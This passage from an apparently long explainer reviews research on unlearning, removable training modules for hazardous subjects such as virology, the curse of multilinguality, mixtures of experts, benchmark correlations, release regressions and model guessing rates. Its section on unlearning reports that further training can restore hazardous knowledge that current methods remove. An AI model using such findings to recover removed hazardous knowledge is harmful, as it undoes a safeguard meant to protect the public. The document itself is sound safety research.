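At any given level of general ability, the resulting model was worse at biology than either a model trained without biology articles or one trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. On the last three subjects, it did worse than the first of those models but better than the second. On general topics, it was slightly worse than a model trained normally on everything, about as much as if that model had been trained with 5% less computing power.

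The method also works well when some text is mislabelled. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained a model on English and Spanish stories, aiming to remove the Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled. Training on these 144 million tokens could have changed any weight in the network. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on about 1 million tokens of it. Once the labelled Spanish had made the special group of weights good at Spanish, the unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the same group.

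Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several removable subjects at once. They gave a model with 800 million weights four small modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module, and half the time it also trains the shared weights. The developer can raise that proportion to make the model better at the subject, but then more of the knowledge remains when the module is removed.

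In a test with children's stories on 48 topics, each score was the fraction of a normal model's training needed to reach the same loss. A small model scored 0.94 on the main topics, compared with 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. With only the module for alien encounters switched on, it scored 0.99 on that topic and 0.61 on stories about deadlines, one of the topics switched off. The filtered model scored 0.65 on deadlines without training on any stories about them. Knowledge of English and of stories in general is most of what a model needs to predict a story about a deadline, and no one wants to remove that knowledge.

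Roland and colleagues also compared models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. In larger models, removal reduced performance on the removed subjects more, while the loss on everything else stayed small. This is encouraging, because the opposite result would have suggested that larger models entangle their knowledge more. But most of the retained text was general web pages, code and scientific papers, so a loss in a field close to virology, such as immunology, might not show. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since used the technique to remove unwanted behaviour, rather than knowledge, from models with up to 32 billion weights.

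### Shared features or present technique?

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. RMU takes at most about a thousand training steps on a finished model. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training, but the developer has to decide what to leave out before training starts and must train a separate model for every combination of subjects. Removable modules provide all the combinations in one training run. For the five versions that Roland and colleagues compared, this took about a fifth of the computation that filtering did.

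The unlearning methods that do the least damage to a model's other abilities are also the least thorough. Further training can restore much of the knowledge that RMU and similar methods remove, far faster than a model could learn it from scratch, so the removal is shallower than test scores suggest.

Most of the damage to fluency and to knowledge far from the unlearned topic comes from current unlearning methods. On the same Zephyr model, RMU removed more hazardous biology knowledge than LLMU and did a small fraction of the harm to everything else. Filtering and gradient routing also do little general damage, so nothing about the knowledge itself makes that damage necessary. Limited capacity doesn't explain the damage either, since the model has to hold less than before.

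Damage to nearby knowledge is harder to avoid, but part of it is avoidable too. The loss of Spain's capital is a fault of the method, because the two facts are independent and a model can know one without the other. In the network with two weights, some setting gives the right answer to one input and 0 to another, however similar they are. But the setting becomes more extreme as the inputs become more similar. The second weight has to be −0.58 when they are 60 degrees apart and −5.7 when they are 10 degrees apart. Forgetting one fact while keeping a similar one is therefore possible in principle, but it takes a larger change to the weights, which puts other knowledge at risk.

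Even a perfect method would probably cause some loss. The Wikipedia model that never saw biology articles was worse at medicine, and a model that has lost its biology should be too, unless the method can keep what biology taught it about medicine. Rinberg and colleagues also point out that a model can sometimes work out removed knowledge from harmless pieces it still has, so removing that knowledge completely would mean removing those pieces as well. How much a developer must give up therefore depends on how thorough the removal has to be. Removing an isolated fact such as a birthday may cause almost no other loss. Removing hazardous virology, which builds on ordinary virology, probably can't avoid some, though likely much less than the 97% lost with RMU.

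## Do large models trade one skill for another?

A general-purpose model learns most of its skills together, during pretraining on one large mixture of text. Training keeps exercising all of these skills, so new learning should rarely overwrite old learning. Learning one skill may still leave a model worse at another if the two compete for weights or for a share of the training text. Researchers have measured this effect best in multilingual models.

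### The curse of multilinguality

According to *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (2026), Alexis Conneau and colleagues found in 2020 that as a model of fixed size learned more languages, those with little text of their own improved at first because they benefited from the others, but performance in each language eventually fell. Researchers call this decline the curse of multilinguality and usually explain it as competition for the model's weights.

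Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, trained more than 10,000 small models on over 250 languages. For a language with little text, adding a moderate amount of text in other languages helped as much as adding up to 33% more text in that language. For languages with plenty of text, adding other languages consistently made performance worse. As the amount of text grew, adding other languages began to hurt performance in both groups, probably because the models, which had at most 45 million weights, had too little capacity.

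Added languages harm larger models less, and *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) notes that they may hardly harm the largest at all. *Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language* (2024) went from one language to four while keeping the total at 515 billion tokens, and found no significant drop in English, French or German performance. But the French, German and Spanish text was all translated from English, so a French document could teach the model facts that also helped it in English, which makes this an easier test than one using unrelated texts.

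*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) attributes the curse of multilinguality to both limited capacity and training mixtures that give too much weight to languages whose available text is poor. Since poor text would hurt a model in any language, part of the curse may be unrelated to the number of languages.

A model can use some of what it knows about one language in others. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) argues that a model of limited size could, in principle, represent meanings well in every language while keeping translations of the same word close together. Spelling and grammar are harder to share, so each new language probably still needs some weights of its own.

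### How much larger must the model be?

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, put numbers on the curse, using 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion weights. They fitted this formula to the loss in a single language:

loss = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens in that one language. L∞ is the loss that no amount of training can remove, and the other letters are constants. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited text. If languages had no effect on one another, φ and ψ would both be zero.

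The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. If a developer quadruples the number of languages but keeps the model size and the amount of text per language the same, the second term grows by about 16% and the third shrinks by about 5%. So the languages compete for the model's weights, but training on them together also reduces the amount of text the model needs in each one to perform equally well.

To quadruple the number of languages without losing performance, the developer needs 1.4 times as many weights and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. By the same formula, doubling the languages takes about 18% more weights. Four separate models, each with a quarter of the languages, would together need four times as many weights as one of them, so the languages in a joint model evidently share most of its weights. Sharing saves very little computation, though. Training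 computation grows roughly with weights times tokens, so the joint model needs about 3.8 times (1.4 × 2.74) as much as one of the separate models, while all four together need four times as much.

The extra 40% is best read as an upper limit on crowding out, because the formula describes models trained in the usual way and a better method might fit the same languages into fewer weights. The formula also assumes equal amounts of text in every language, and the largest models in the study were far smaller than today's leading ones.

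### Which languages help each other?

Longpre and colleagues also compared a model trained on one language with a model that divided its training equally between that language and another:

transfer score = (2d − tokens the two-language model needed) / d

Here d is 42 billion tokens, the amount the one-language model trained on. The two-language model trained until it reached the same loss. If it needed exactly twice as many tokens, the second language made no difference and the score is 0. A score of −0.2 means that it needed 10% more text in the first language than the one-language model did. The researchers measured 80 language pairs directly, using models with 2 billion weights, and estimated the rest from other training results.

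Closely related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese or Swedish and Norwegian, helped each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and French for 16. But the average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so the models typically learned two languages more slowly together. Limited capacity is unlikely to be the reason. Even 84 billion tokens is only 42 per weight in these models, while the small English model that Marek and colleagues trained to capacity had seen 17,000 per weight.

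One language can help another without being helped in return. Across all pairs, the scores in the two directions were almost unrelated (correlation −0.11), although they were similar for closely related languages such as French and Spanish.

It is unclear why similar languages help. Longpre and colleagues found that a shared script mattered more than a shared language family, and they suggest that the main benefit comes from shared pieces of words. Chang and colleagues found that similar grammar mattered and shared vocabulary added little. Chang's models were much smaller, which might explain the difference. Languages with the same script also tend to have other things in common, such as borrowed words and subject matter.

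### Predicting the effect of a mixture

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how much of each kind of text to include. Longpre and colleagues' second formula estimates what the whole mixture is worth to one language:

effective text = own text + sum over partner languages of (τ × partner's text) + τ' × all other text

If τ is 0.1 for a partner language, ten of its tokens are worth one token of the language itself. Repeated text counts for less. The formula explained 82% of the variation in loss across mixtures not used to fit it, compared with 66% when the researchers treated all the other languages alike. This suggests that it matters which other languages are in the mixture, as well as how many. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) similarly uses the total transfer within a mixture to predict the loss in English, French, German and Korean.

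The same approach could show whether training on computer code improves reasoning, as long as researchers distinguish between replacing general text with code and adding code to it. If they replace a tenth of the general text with code and reasoning improves, code helps reasoning more than the text it replaced. The model may still know fewer facts, simply because it was trained on less text about them. To find out whether code itself does harm, researchers would have to add it and leave the general text unchanged. Harmon and colleagues' code models don't provide this comparison, because their extra code came after general pretraining.

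### Experts and routers

Many large models are mixtures of experts, a design that might reduce interference. In an ordinary network, every token passes through all the weights in a layer. In a mixture of experts, much of the layer consists of separate blocks, called experts, and a small router chooses among them. For each token, the router

1. takes the dot product of the layer's activity with a direction for each expert, which gives each expert a score;
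2. picks the experts with the highest scores, for example 2 out of 64;
3. adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the expert with the higher score.

The other experts do not process that token, and training on it leaves their weights almost unchanged. If Spanish and computer code used different experts, they could not interfere with each other in those experts, but they would still share the router and the attention heads.

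Despite their name, experts need not specialise in a subject. The router assigns each token separately, and developers usually train it to distribute tokens about equally among the experts, which may spread a single language across many of them. Routing can also cause masking, because a router changed by later training may send an old kind of input to the wrong expert while the right one is still intact.

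Giving languages their own weights seems to help. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes two designs that do this, one with a module for each language and one with separate models for groups of languages. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* reports that the separate models did better than jointly trained ones across 16 languages. But in both designs researchers decided which weights each language would use, so the results provide little evidence about routers that must learn these assignments. A fair test would add languages to a routed model and to an ordinary one with the same total number of weights, then compare how much performance each loses on its earlier languages.

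### Why test scores rise together

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if skills competed strongly. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 versions of leading models that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored on the same 12 tests. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also found positive correlations for all 28 pairs among eight tests. The research organisation Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.79 between tests of the same kind and 0.68 between tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding.

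These correlations don't rule out trade-offs. Suppose each model has a fixed budget to divide between mathematics and writing. One has 10 units and splits them 6 and 4, while another has 30 and splits them 12 and 18. The second is better at both, even though neither could have improved at one skill without getting worse at the other.

The budgets of real models have grown quickly. In Zhu's data, a single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation shared by the tests, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. When Zhu removed the trend over time, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, though with so few models the true fall could be zero. Epoch AI adds that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlations between tests.

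Trade-offs should be easier to see after removing the pattern that all the tests share. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* did this and found a weak second pattern, in which models that were unusually good at agent tasks such as operating computers were unusually bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fitted it best were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. This is poor evidence that the skills conflict, because the method forces some tests to count negatively in the second pattern. Every test counts positively in the first pattern, and the second has to be at right angles to it. Epoch AI attributes the second pattern to Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

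Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves every skill at once. In a "contingent" world, the skills are unrelated and each takes separate work to improve, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world.

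### When a new release gets worse

Developers sometimes admit that a new model is worse at something. In January 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the company had "screwed up" the writing of GPT-5.2, which users found harder to read than GPT-4.5's. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* quotes him explaining that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". Futurism's *Regression to Mean* responded by asking whether leading models can keep excelling at everything. But Altman was describing a shortage of developers' time, so a later version could write better without getting worse at code. Training for coding might also have changed weights that good writing relied on, but Altman's remarks don't show whether it did.

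In November 2026 Altman made a similar comment about GPT-6.2, saying that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, found Astra, the larger version of GPT-6.2, brilliant at hard problems but poor at working out what a user wanted.

Outside tests also show regressions. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the smaller version, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on a general index but three points lower on a coding index. The coding drop came mainly from a 14-point fall on one test, where the new model left out key facts more often. It may know less about code or just give shorter answers, and asking it for more detail would help to tell which.

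An earlier case looks more like a change in how long the model works on a task. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of tasks from 44 occupations, although it did better on most other tests. Astra took only 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have scored lower because it stopped sooner. Making Astra continue for as long as Sol would show whether it had also lost skill.

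### Guessing

Leading models differ enormously in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks difficult factual questions and defines a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only questions that the model did not get right, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of all answers were wrong. The next table uses figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The last column multiplies the rate by the share of questions the model did not get right. Claude's share of correct answers is calculated from its net score of 48, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

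| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also had a rate of 50%, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had 59%.

Other releases don't fit the apparent pattern in the table that models must guess more to gain knowledge. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell from 92% to 51% on an earlier version of the test, while the share of correct answers rose by four points. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon's share of correct answers on that version was five points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but it may not have had less knowledge. Suppose a model has learned 45% of the answers and guesses the rest, and one guess in ten is right. It scores 50.5%. If it stops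 guessing, its score drops to 45%, even though it has the same knowledge.

So guessing is at least partly a behaviour that training can change, and a developer who trains a model for tests that count only right answers will encourage guessing, deliberately or not. Declining the right questions also takes skill, because a model that declined at random would be as likely to withhold a right answer as a wrong one. Researchers could compare two models' knowledge by requiring both to answer every question.

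### Telling the causes apart

A skill can suffer because of interference in the weights, because it got too little text or attention, or because the developer preferred different behaviour. Researchers can rule out a shortage of text by keeping the old material constant while adding new material. In Longpre and colleagues' formula for languages, a model of fixed size still performs worse with each added language when the text per language stays the same, so less text does not fully explain the curse of multilinguality.

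For a case like GPT-5.2's writing, OpenAI could train two copies of one model on the same writing examples and give only one copy extra training in code. If that copy wrote worse, the code training would have interfered with its writing. If gentler training or more writing practice removed the loss without enlarging the model, the interference would be overwriting. If both copies wrote equally well, neglect would be the better explanation. Outsiders can test for changes in behaviour by varying the instructions, but they can't run this experiment without the weights and the training data.

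The last of the four predictions from readers and image networks was that some old skills would improve, most likely those that share features with the new one. Evidence from training models on several languages supports this well. Languages with little text gain from training on others, and similar languages help each other most. English, which has the most text, gains least. Rising scores across released models are much weaker evidence, because developers train for many skills at once.

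Earlier training that helps a model at first can later hold it back. For each of eight languages, Longpre and colleagues took a new model and one that had already learned hundreds of languages, and trained both on that language alone. The multilingual model was ahead at first, but the new model overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers do not know why.
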